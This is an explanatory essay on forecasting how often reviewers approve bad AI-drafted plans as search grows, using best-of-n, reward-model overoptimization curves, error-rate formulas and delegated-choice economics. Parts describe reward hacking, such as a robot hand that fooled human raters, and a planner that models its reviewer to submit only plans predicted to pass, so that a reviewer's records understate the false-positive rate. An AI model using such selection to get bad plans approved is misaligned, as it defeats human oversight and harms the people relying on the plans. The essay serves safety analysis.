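# Forecasting how often reviewers approve bad plans as search grows: the evidence from best-of-n and reward-model overoptimization curves

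## Search, review and the problem of selected errors

An AI system can draft plans for a large project while people decide whether to go ahead. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. It gives the goal, a budget and a deadline to a planner, a system that generates and searches among candidate plans. The planner drafts several hundred plans that differ in site, suppliers, order of construction and safety margins. It scores them all, discards most, and passes the top few to a reviewer, who is either a human or a model standing in for one. The reviewer approves or rejects each plan, and contractors then carry out an approved one. Eric Drexler proposed roughly this division of labour in an essay on "open agencies", in which generative models produce diverse plans, critics help to select among them and separate agents do the work. His examples include building a factory and developing a drug.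 Part of the appeal is that reviewers can inspect a written plan before anyone acts on it.

Scores can be wrong, and so can reviewers. A plan may assume that a supplier can deliver in March when it can't, and the reviewer may miss this. If the planner drafted a single plan, its score would be too high about as often as too low. With several hundred drafts, the plan with the top score may be unusually good or may have an unusually large error in its favour, but most often it is somewhat of both. Each extra draft raises the chance of finding a better plan, but also the chance of finding one that only looks better.

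### A small example with noisy scores

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest illustration, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are each worth zero, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten worthless options and 2.51 with a hundred.

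Real plans differ in worth, so search also turns up better ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss a toy model of this case, in which the score equals the true value plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution and both average zero, a plan with score *s* is worth on average *s* × *V* / (*V* + *W*), where *V* is the variance of the true values and *W* the variance of the noise. Set both variances to one, and exactly half of any high score is real:

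| Plans drafted | Average score of the top plan | Its average true value | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Here, the plan picked from a thousand is worth about twice as much as the plan picked from ten, but its score also overstates its value by about twice as much. So a growing gap between score and value does not by itself mean that the chosen plans are getting worse. How much of the score reflects real value depends on the size of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of three instead of one, the plan picked from a hundred scores 7.93 on average but is worth only 0.79.

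Approval adds a second round of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns language models that propose changes, measure them and keep the best-measured one, includes a calculation that applies directly here. Suppose a plan would leave the company worse off by some amount *e*, and a reviewer's estimate of its value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. If the reviewer approves whenever the plan looks better than doing nothing, approval requires a favourable error larger than *e*, which happens about 16% of the time. When approved, the plan is overrated by 1.53*e* on average, so it looks mildly beneficial despite being harmful.

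### Reward models, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A planner that searches over hundreds of drafts can't ask a person about each one. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score outputs as a human judge would. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a model to score each summary so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds of a person preferring the first. A difference of zero predicts an even split, and a difference of one predicts that about 73% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring summary. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so anyone comparing two reward models has to put their scores on a common scale first.

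Researchers call the model that produces the outputs a policy because they treat it as a probability distribution, meaning it produces some texts often and others rarely for the same request. The base policy is the model before any optimization against the reward model.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The developer draws *n* outputs from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest (OpenAI, *Measuring Goodhart's law*). With *n* = 1 there is no search. Increasing *n* changes which output is selected but leaves the policy itself unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at *n* = 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% of the policy's outputs, as ranked by the reward model, about half the time. A reward model could therefore rank the other 99% perfectly and still make poor selections.

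Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model by sampling outputs and rating them with the reward model. Over many rounds, the policy learns to produce high-scoring outputs more often. It can move much further from its starting point than best-of-n, which only picks from what the base policy already writes. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as mathematics problems. No program can verify in advance that a factory plan is good, so scores that stand in for human judgement remain hard to avoid for such plans.

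### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

The proxy reward is the score that the developer optimizes in place of something harder to measure. Testing how well it stands in for that target requires a second measure, the gold reward, which is treated as the truth. Human judgements would be the natural choice, but estimating preferences precisely at many levels of search takes a very large number of them. Gao and colleagues instead used a synthetic setup in which one large reward model replaced the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized outputs against the smaller models. The large model supplied the gold reward and the smaller ones the proxy reward, so the experimenters could measure both for every selected output. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, on a common scale.

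This general worry predates language models. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It doesn't quantify how far one can optimize a measure before it stops being useful, but experiments with proxy and gold reward can estimate this.

### The typical curve

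As the amount of search increases, the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold reward also rises at first, but more slowly, then flattens and may fall. Gao and colleagues saw the full rise and fall with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Optimizing past the point where gold reward stops rising is called overoptimization. The noisy-score example above can't produce a fall, because in that example the true value of the chosen plan always increases with its score. A falling gold reward means that the errors have some structure. For instance, the reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but is false for the very long answers that heavy optimization produces.

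The fall also appears when people judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with optimization ranging from light to heavy, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, human preference scores fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

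Recent experiments make a fall in gold reward look less inevitable. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on small open models and found that gold reward levelled off while proxy reward kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They attributed the plateau to a penalty that kept each policy close to its starting point. Gui and colleagues studied best-of-n on tasks with checkable answers and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare in public data and occurred only in code generation. They produced one in mathematics by showing a reward model the answers without the question. The share of correct selections then peaked at *n* = 4 and had dropped by about six percentage points at *n* = 256. With the question visible, the same reward model showed no clear downturn.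 Whether gold reward falls therefore depends on the reward model and the task.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows an extreme form of the effect in a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. At every step the planner drafts 256 short plans, a reward model scores them, and the arm makes the first move of a weighted average of the plans. Gentle search spreads the weight widely, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the top-scoring plans. One of the two authors compared 300 pairs of video clips to train the reward model, which then agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search and in none with hard search. In recorded episodes of hard search, it pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle. Hard search succeeded every time when it used the true reward to score plans, so the failure came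 from the learned score.

The 97% was measured on randomly chosen pairs of clips, so it did not show how well the model would rank a planner's drafts. Those drafts resemble each other far more than random clips do, and the planner needs the model to order these near-ties correctly. Another of Bakshi and Bose's reward models for the drawer, trained on 500 synthetic labels, ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own drafts had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. The result did not hold for every task in their study. When the task was to open a window with the arm, harder search helped however few labels they used.

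In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that whether search helps or hurts depends on how large the planner's prediction errors are. Their planners predict how the scene will look after each candidate sequence of actions, then pick the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. When prediction errors are small, most failures occur because the planner never tried a good sequence, so a larger search is a sensible remedy. When the errors are large, the best-scoring candidate is "mostly the most overrated one". On one set of robot-arm tasks, the same score separated successes from failures well when they applied it to real outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all when they applied it to predicted outcomes (0.54). A reviewer who reads a plan for the factory is also judging a predicted outcome, because the factory doesn't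 exist yet.

### From the curve to a forecast

None of these experiments had a reviewer who could reject the selected plan before anyone used it. The forecasting problem is to use a curve of proxy and gold reward to predict how fast the error share (the proportion of approved plans that are bad) will grow as the planner searches harder when there is such a reviewer. The error share might not grow at all over some range, since more search made the chosen plan better on average in the table above.

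The curve alone does not show how often reviewers approve bad plans, for two reasons. First, it shows average gold reward, and the same average can come from very different shares of bad plans. If every selected plan has a gold reward of 1, the average is 1. If 95% have a gold reward of 1.3 and the other 5% are disasters at −4.7, the average is also 1, but only the second set contains disasters for a reviewer to catch. Second, gold reward stands in for the human's verdict, and the human can be wrong. Gao and colleagues state that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. People watching the hand approved of what they saw. A plan that wins approval in the same way would have a high gold reward and still be bad.

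Forecasting how often reviewers approve bad plans takes eight steps. First, the forecaster defines the error, because "reviewers approve bad plans" can refer to several different proportions. The second step is to measure how much the planner has searched, which a count of drafts gives only for best-of-n. Third, the forecaster uses short fitted formulas to find how far proxy and gold reward have separated at that amount of search. The fourth step is to convert that gap into an error share. Models have mostly stood in for people up to this point, so the fifth step is to check the result against studies with human reviewers. Sixth, if several reviewers vote on each plan, the forecaster allows for the mistakes they have in common. The seventh step is to extrapolate to planners more capable than any in the experiments. Gao and colleagues advise caution here, because a system able to manipulate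 its reward model on purpose might not follow their curves. Finally, the forecaster sets a limit on how hard the planner may search before its plans go to review.

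## Choosing which error to forecast

Whether approval errors grow with search depends on how the company picks a plan and which errors it counts. With the same planner and reviewer, the share of approved plans that are bad can stay at about 1.1% however many plans the planner drafts, while the chance of approving at least one bad plan rises from 0.5% towards 100%.

### The error share and the false-positive rate

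For simplicity, call a plan good if it would leave the company better off than doing nothing, and bad otherwise. Three quantities then describe the planner and the reviewer. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the same ones to analyse language models whose answers an imperfect verifier accepts or rejects:

- *p* is the proportion of the planner's drafts that are good.
- *t*, the true-acceptance rate, is the probability that the reviewer approves a plan, given that the plan is good.
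- *f*, the false-positive rate, is the probability that the reviewer approves a plan, given that the plan is bad.

Suppose *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01. Of 1,000 drafts, 500 are good, and the reviewer approves 450 of those. The other 500 are bad, and the reviewer approves 5. So 5 of the 455 approved plans are bad, which is an error share of 1.1%. In general,

error share = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

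The share of approved drafts that are bad is the chance that a draft is bad and the reviewer approves it, divided by the chance that the reviewer approves a draft, good or bad.

The false-positive rate and the error share are nearly equal in this example only because half the drafts are good. Suppose the same reviewer worked with a planner whose drafts are good 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 drafts, 10 would be good and 990 bad, and the reviewer would approve 9 of the good ones and about 10 of the bad ones. The reviewer would still catch 99% of bad plans, but more than half of the approved plans would be bad. A company that reports a 1% false-positive rate from a balanced test set has therefore given little information about how many of the plans it carries out will be bad.

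The ratio of bad approvals to good ones is (1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/*t*. The reviewer affects this ratio only through *f*/*t*. If the reviewer becomes stricter and approves half as many plans of each kind, the error share is unchanged, but the planner has to draft twice as many plans for each approval.

### Taking any approved plan

One selection rule is to take any approved plan. The company could have drafts reviewed one at a time and carry out the first to pass, or have them all reviewed and carry out an approved plan chosen at random. These are equivalent, since choosing at random is like shuffling the drafts and taking the first that passes.

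Under this rule, the error share does not depend on *n*, the number of drafts the planner is allowed. If each draft is an independent attempt at the same project, earlier rejections don't affect the next draft or how the reviewer judges it. The first plan to pass is therefore a typical approved plan, and 1.1% of approved plans are bad.

More drafts do raise the chance that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. Write *a* = *pt* for the chance that a draft is good and passes, and *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* for the chance that a draft passes at all. Then

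chance of ending with a good plan = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

The first factor is the proportion of approved plans that are good. The second is the chance that at least one draft passes, since the reviewer rejects all *n* drafts with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. In the example, *a* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.455, and the chance of ending with a good plan is 45% with one draft, 70% with two, 94% with five and 98.7% with ten. That chance can never exceed *a*/*s*, or 98.9%.

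The chance of ending with a bad plan also rises, from 0.5% with one draft to 1.1% with ten, because fewer searches end with nothing approved. So a company that counts bad plans per project will see errors grow with search even under this rule, though the growth is small and nearly stops by the tenth draft.

Review also lowers the chance of a good outcome when the planner gets only one attempt. In the example, the chance falls from 50% to 45% because the reviewer rejects a tenth of the good plans and nothing replaces them. Iyengar found the same pattern in data from a coding agent working on real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% when a model had to approve its patch first.

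Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described the ceiling earlier, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They studied language models that write programs until one passes a benchmark's unit tests, and used a larger set of hidden tests to check which passing programs were correct. More attempts can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has an upper limit no matter how many attempts a model gets. For many of the weaker models, that limit was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study.

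Their results also show why the two error rates need separate names. Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often if a weaker model had written them, so weaker models had the higher error share. But Iyengar, who reanalysed data from the same study, found that wrong programs were more likely to pass if a stronger model had written them. The rate of "false positives" therefore falls with capability if the denominator is all programs that passed, but rises if it is all wrong programs.

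Two studies tested how well these formulas predict actual results. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models that solve problems with 12 that verify solutions, and let each solver try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. An estimate of the eventual gain in accuracy, which needs only one round of verification, predicted the observed gains across the 144 pairs. The correlation was much stronger at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because the formula estimates the limit. Iyengar compared the formula with a power law, a curve that keeps growing, in forecasts of up to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated verifier, the formula missed by 1.9 percentage points on average and the power law by 7.6. With real program tests, the formula's advantage shrank to 0.6 points. So the ceiling is real, but measuring a reviewer's error rates doesn't always give a much better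 forecast than fitting a curve.

### Mixing easy and hard projects

The error share stays constant only for projects with the same *p*, *t* and *f*. Stroebl and colleagues found that, across a whole benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. The models finished easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

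Their model divides tasks into easy and hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama's attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the error-share formula, 3.6% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. With one attempt per task, 16% of all accepted programs are wrong. This rises to 28% if Llama may keep trying until every task has an accepted program, even though neither Llama nor the tests have got worse.

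This matters for deciding when to stop. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. When they assumed errors were more harmful still, the best number could be zero.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the error share separately for easy and hard projects and average the results, weighting each by how often such projects reach approval. Pooling all projects first gives the wrong answer. On the software issues above, Iyengar roughly halved the forecast error, from 5.35 to 2.74 points, by letting the verifier's error rates differ between issues.

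### Taking the top-scored plan

Best-of-*n* experiments use a different selection rule: they select the top-scored output without any review. The reliability of the highest scores then matters more than the average reliability of approved plans, and it may be higher or lower than that average.

In Iyengar's comparison of the two rules, the better rule depended on the type of problem. On competition mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer that model judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for an answer that a single judge had accepted.

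It is also hard to learn about the top of the range from small searches. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any record of best-of-*n* results up to a given *n* is compatible with accuracy eventually approaching either 0% or 100%. In one of their experiments, several verifiers gave almost identical results on a mathematics question up to *n* = 3 and then diverged. Forecasts from reward curves therefore have to assume something about the shape of the curve.

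A human reviewer can drift from the first rule into this one without noticing. A reviewer who would approve any plan that looks sound when there are three may approve only those that look outstanding when there are three hundred. The threshold then rises with *n*, which changes both *t* and *f*. Dorner and colleagues show that accepting any answer above a threshold gives, as the threshold keeps rising, the same limiting accuracy as always taking the top score. The error share is independent of *n* only if the reviewer's standard does not change with *n*.

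### Letting the planner choose among approved plans

Now suppose that several plans pass and the planner decides which one the company carries out. The reviewer approves a given draft in error with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so the chance that at least one bad plan passes is

1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)*f*)ⁿ.

With the same planner and reviewer as before, (1 − *p*)*f* is 0.005:

| Plans drafted | Average number approved | Error share under a random choice | Chance that at least one bad plan passes |
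|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 45.5 | 1.1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 455 | 1.1% | 99.3% |

The chance that the reviewer approves at least one bad plan passes one half at 139 drafts. While this chance is small, it is roughly *n*(1 − *p*)*f*, so keeping it constant with ten times as many drafts requires a false-positive rate ten times lower. To keep it at 1% with 1,000 drafts, the reviewer could approve only about 2 of every 100,000 bad plans. It would be hard even to verify that a human reviewer was that reliable.

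The last column gives the rate of bad outcomes only for a planner that takes a bad plan whenever one passes. If the planner's preferences are unrelated to whether a plan is good, the rate stays at 1.1%. Most cases probably lie in between. For example, if the planner prefers a bad plan on one project in ten, and its preferences on the other nine are unrelated to quality, the company carries out a bad plan 4.9% of the time with 100 drafts and 10.9% with 1,000. Forecasting under this rule therefore requires an estimate of the planner's preferences in addition to *p*, *t* and *f*, and that estimate is likely to be the least certain of the four.

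A planner can prefer bad plans without being hostile. One that favours quick construction will tend to favour plans that skip soil tests. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) gives a similar example from business, in which division managers may propose projects that need large investments because they want bigger divisions.

The table also assumes that drafts are independent, but a planner's drafts may be close copies. If they come in groups of ten that the reviewer always judges alike, 1,000 drafts give only 100 separate chances of a mistake, and the last figure in the table falls from 99.3% to 39%. Iyengar lists near-duplicates among the things the formula leaves out.

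Bits are another measure of the planner's influence. A choice among *m* plans conveys up to log₂(*m*) bits, so a choice between two conveys at most one. With 100 drafts, about 45 pass, which gives the planner up to 5.5 bits of influence over the outcome. With 1,000 drafts, it has up to 8.8 bits. Since one approved plan in 91 is bad, singling out a bad one takes about 6.5 bits, which the planner has at around 200 drafts. These figures are upper limits because two approved plans may lead to much the same factory. If the company draws from the approved plans at random, the planner has no influence through that choice, but it still influences the result through what it drafts. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, an essay about confining a hostile system, draws the same contrast between a one-bit report of success and an answer that the system picks. Its author later withdrew the scheme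 built on that contrast.

### What economists found about delegated choice

Economists have studied this arrangement for decades, usually with a firm's headquarters as the reviewer and one of its divisions as the planner. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), headquarters can verify the characteristics of the project the division picks but doesn't know which other projects were available. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the reviewer announces what it will accept, the planner proposes one option, and the reviewer accepts it if it qualifies.

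In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) prove a seemingly reassuring result about an agent who examines *n* options and shows a reviewer only one. If the reviewer sets a suitable minimum value for acceptable options, they can expect at least half the value they would have got by examining all *n* themselves, however much the agent's interests differ from theirs. If an option's value to one side is independent of its value to the other, the guarantee rises to about 63% under mild conditions.

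But the proof assumes the reviewer judges the proposed option's value correctly. The worst an agent with other interests can then do is propose its favorite among the options that really meet the standard. If the reviewer makes mistakes, some bad plans also appear to meet the standard, and a larger search is more likely to find one. In this model, conflicting preferences alone do limited damage, and so does a 1% false-positive rate when the choice among approved plans is random. The 39% in the table requires both conflicting preferences and false positives. The reviewer also needs to know *n* to set the right minimum, and in practice the planner may be the only one who knows it.

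### Seeing every plan or only one

So far the reviewer has judged all *n* plans. This is slow, but it lets the company know how many plans there were, choose among the approved ones itself, and stop the search when it likes. Guo and Shmaya show that a reviewer also does better when the agent may propose several projects, partly because the reviewer then has a better fallback than rejecting everything. They judge the reviewer's results by the most the reviewer could lose compared with the reviewer's favourite available project. By this measure, the reviewer gets the full benefit from just two proposals, the project the agent wants and the reviewer's favourite. Here too, the reviewer knows what each proposal is worth.

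A planner that shows the reviewer a single plan can first predict how the reviewer would react to many drafts. It drops the ones it expects to fail and submits the one it prefers among the rest. If its predictions are perfect, the table still applies, and a planner that looks for a bad plan among 100 drafts gets one approved 39% of the time. But the reviewer's records show only one review and one approval.

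Imperfect predictions still help the planner, though less than perfect ones. Suppose the reviewer would approve 100 of 10,000 bad plans. The planner's model of the reviewer correctly picks out 90 of those 100, but also mistakenly picks out 10% of the 9,900 that the reviewer would reject. A plan submitted from this selection passes with probability 90/1,080, or 8.3%. If the model mistakenly picks out only 1% of the rejects, the probability is 48%. The reviewer is no more careless than before, and a test on ordinary drafts would still show a false-positive rate of 1%. The rate on submitted plans is higher because the planner submits only plans that its model predicts the reviewer will approve.

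A reviewer can partly correct for this if they know about the selection and the errors are random. Suppose a planner runs a hundred noisy simulations of one factory plan and reports only the best result. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one, the best result is too high by 2.51 on average, as in the optimizer's curse with a hundred options, but with a standard deviation of only about 0.43. A reviewer who knows there were a hundred simulations can subtract 2.51 and get a better estimate than a single simulation would have given. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove that such selection always helps the person deciding when the noise is normal, though with some other kinds of noise it always hurts. Their result assumes that the evaluator anticipates the selection, as they state in an earlier version. A reviewer who thinks the report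 comes from a single simulation overrates the plan by 2.51 on average.

People may not make this correction well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment based on the same theory, in which one participant could select the evidence and another decided whether to approve. The participants who selected evidence behaved as the theory predicted and always gained from being able to select, but those who decided departed significantly from the theory. A planner that looks for a particular reviewer's mistakes is even harder to correct for, because subtracting a fixed amount from a plan's rating doesn't correct for a flaw the reviewer can't see.

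Worries about planners more capable than their reviewers mostly concern this last arrangement, where the planner chooses which single plan to show and predicts the reviewer well. Best-of-*n* experiments differ because a reward model picks the winner, and its errors are not attempts to mislead a reviewer. The experiments most resemble this arrangement when the planner's preference is the learned score itself, so that it submits its top-scored plan and the reviewer acts as a second check. If the reward model learned from the same reviewer's judgements, though, the two checks will tend to miss the same bad plans, and the reviewer will catch fewer than their usual false-positive rate suggests.

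For the factory, a sensible forecast would give the chance that the plan the company carries out is bad, and state the selection rule. With 100 drafts and the numbers used here, that chance is 1.1% if the company draws at random from the approved plans and 39% if the planner chooses and wants a bad one. A forecaster who doesn't know what the planner prefers should report both.

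## Measuring how much search has been done

The forecasts so far measured search by *n*, the number of drafts. This works when a planner draws independent drafts from a fixed policy, but it works badly for a planner that learned from earlier approvals, because its first draft can already be heavily optimized for approval. Even with independent drafts, *n* doesn't measure how strictly the planner selects among them. In Bakshi and Bose's robot-arm study, gentle and hard search both used 256 drafts per step but had opposite results.

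Two other measures of search are KL divergence, which is how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy, and the proxy reward that the selected plans reach.

### KL divergence

Suppose the base policy puts the factory by the river in 50% of its drafts, by the motorway in 40% and on a hillside in 10%. After optimization, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. To get the KL divergence, divide each new share by the old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results using the new shares as weights:

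KL = 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = −0.18 + 0 + 0.55 = 0.37 nats.

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

KL is easiest to interpret when the planner filters its drafts. OpenAI explains that if the planner keeps the first draft that falls in some set, the KL is the negative log of the probability that a base-policy draft falls in that set. Accepting only the top 1% of drafts therefore gives a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and each additional nat means the accepted drafts are 2.7 times rarer.

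The same rule applies when a company takes the first approved plan. In the earlier example 45.5% of drafts pass, so the KL is log(1/0.455), or 0.79 nats, if the reviewer always judges the same plan the same way. It stays at 0.79 whether the company allows ten drafts or a thousand, which fits the constant error share when the company takes the first approved plan. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also shows how to estimate this KL without knowing any probabilities. If the fourth draft is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. In general, the last denominator is one less than the number of drafts. Single estimates are rough, but their average over many searches is right.

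### The formula for best-of-n

Best-of-*n* has its own formula. Assume that the score is continuous, so no two drafts tie, and replace each draft's score with its rank *u*, the fraction of the base policy's drafts that score lower. A single draft is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, so its rank has density 1. The best of *n* drafts ranks below *u* only if all *n* of them do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best draft's rank, *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Without ties, a draft's rank identifies it, so the KL between the policies equals the KL between these two densities:

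KL = ∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of log *u* for the best draft).

That average is −1/*n*, so

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For large *n*, the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the original distribution of drafts is almost a nat less than log *n*. Drawing at random from the top 1/*n* of drafts would give log *n*, and best-of-*n* gives less because the best draft falls outside that group about 37% of the time.

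The table adds two columns for a normally distributed score, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. The last column uses a bound from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which proves that if rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no policy within *K* nats of the base policy can gain more than σ√(2*K*) on average.

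| *n* | KL (nats) | Average score of the best draft | Highest average possible at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-*n* gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. This agrees with theoretical work, summarized in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), that finds best-of-*n* obtains close to the most reward possible for its KL. But the last column is only an upper bound, since a policy can move ten nats from the base policy and gain nothing.

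Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two possible outputs, each produced half the time. Best-of-*n* can at most pick the better one every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy. At *n* = 60,000 the formula gives 10. The formula is accurate when *n* times the base policy's probability of the selected output is far below one, and can be far too high when that product is well above one. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the question "What is the capital of France?", it was already noticeably too high at about *n* = 20.

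The exact wording of a long factory plan is so improbable that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n should be nearly exact, but most of that divergence can come from the choice of wording. Suppose a planner knows only two ways to build the factory and proposes each half the time, but can describe each in millions of ways. Best-of-64 still gives a divergence of 3.2 nats, of which at most 0.69 can concern which factory gets built and the rest concerns how the plan is worded.

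### Why nats are not comparable across optimizers

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same change in reward, both while gold reward rose and while it later fell. They suggest that best-of-*n* searches close to the base policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

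When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons not to use KL to compare methods. One is that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. If the base policy opens one plan in a thousand with a table of contents and training makes it do so every time, that habit alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL. This is more than the KL of best-of-1,000, though the factories in the plans may be no different. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses an identity that separates such changes from those that can affect reward. If outputs are sorted into classes whose members all earn the same reward, the total KL is the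 KL between the two policies' distributions over classes, plus the average KL within each class. Only the first part can affect reward. An ideal optimizer with a KL penalty leaves the second part at zero, but real training may not.

How much KL a change requires also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model, while fine-tuning could move arbitrarily far from it. So for a similar improvement, reinforcement learning uses more nats than best-of-*n* but fewer than supervised fine-tuning.

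The other reason is that a small, well-targeted change can matter a great deal. Suppose the base policy proposes one particular disastrous plan once in a million drafts, and the optimized policy proposes it once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL is about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove an extreme version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the base policy's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning roughly that enormous values are not very rare, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes.

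However, the reward models tested appeared to have light tails, so such tricks required a large KL divergence from the base model. The highest-scoring text the search found was so improbable under the base model that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and barely raise the average reward. Given the proof, a low KL is weak evidence that a planner is safe, but the proof's worst case may be uncommon with current reward models.

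KL is also hard to measure for a trained policy, because an exact calculation would have to sum over every possible text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual alternative of sampling texts from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under that model and its probability under the base model. These estimates are noisy and can be negative, although the true KL never is. The paper's own estimator reduces the noise by computing the divergence over every possible next token at each position. Both methods need the two models' probabilities, which a company that buys access to a planner may not have.

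### Planners that revise, search a tree or learn from approvals

Consider a planner that writes the factory plan in ten sections. For each section it drafts four versions, keeps the one with the highest score, and goes on to the next. Beirami and colleagues analyse this method, blockwise best-of-*n*, as a simple form of tree search. There are at least three defensible values of *n*:

- 4, because the planner writes as much text as four complete plans.
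- About 1,600, because the KL is at most 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, the same as best-of-1,600.
- About a million, because ten choices among four versions allow 4¹⁰ combinations.

The third figure is too high as a measure of selection, because the planner never compares complete plans and may drop a weak opening that would have led to the best plan. The first figure is too low, since Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL with about a tenth of the *n* that ordinary best-of-*n* needs.

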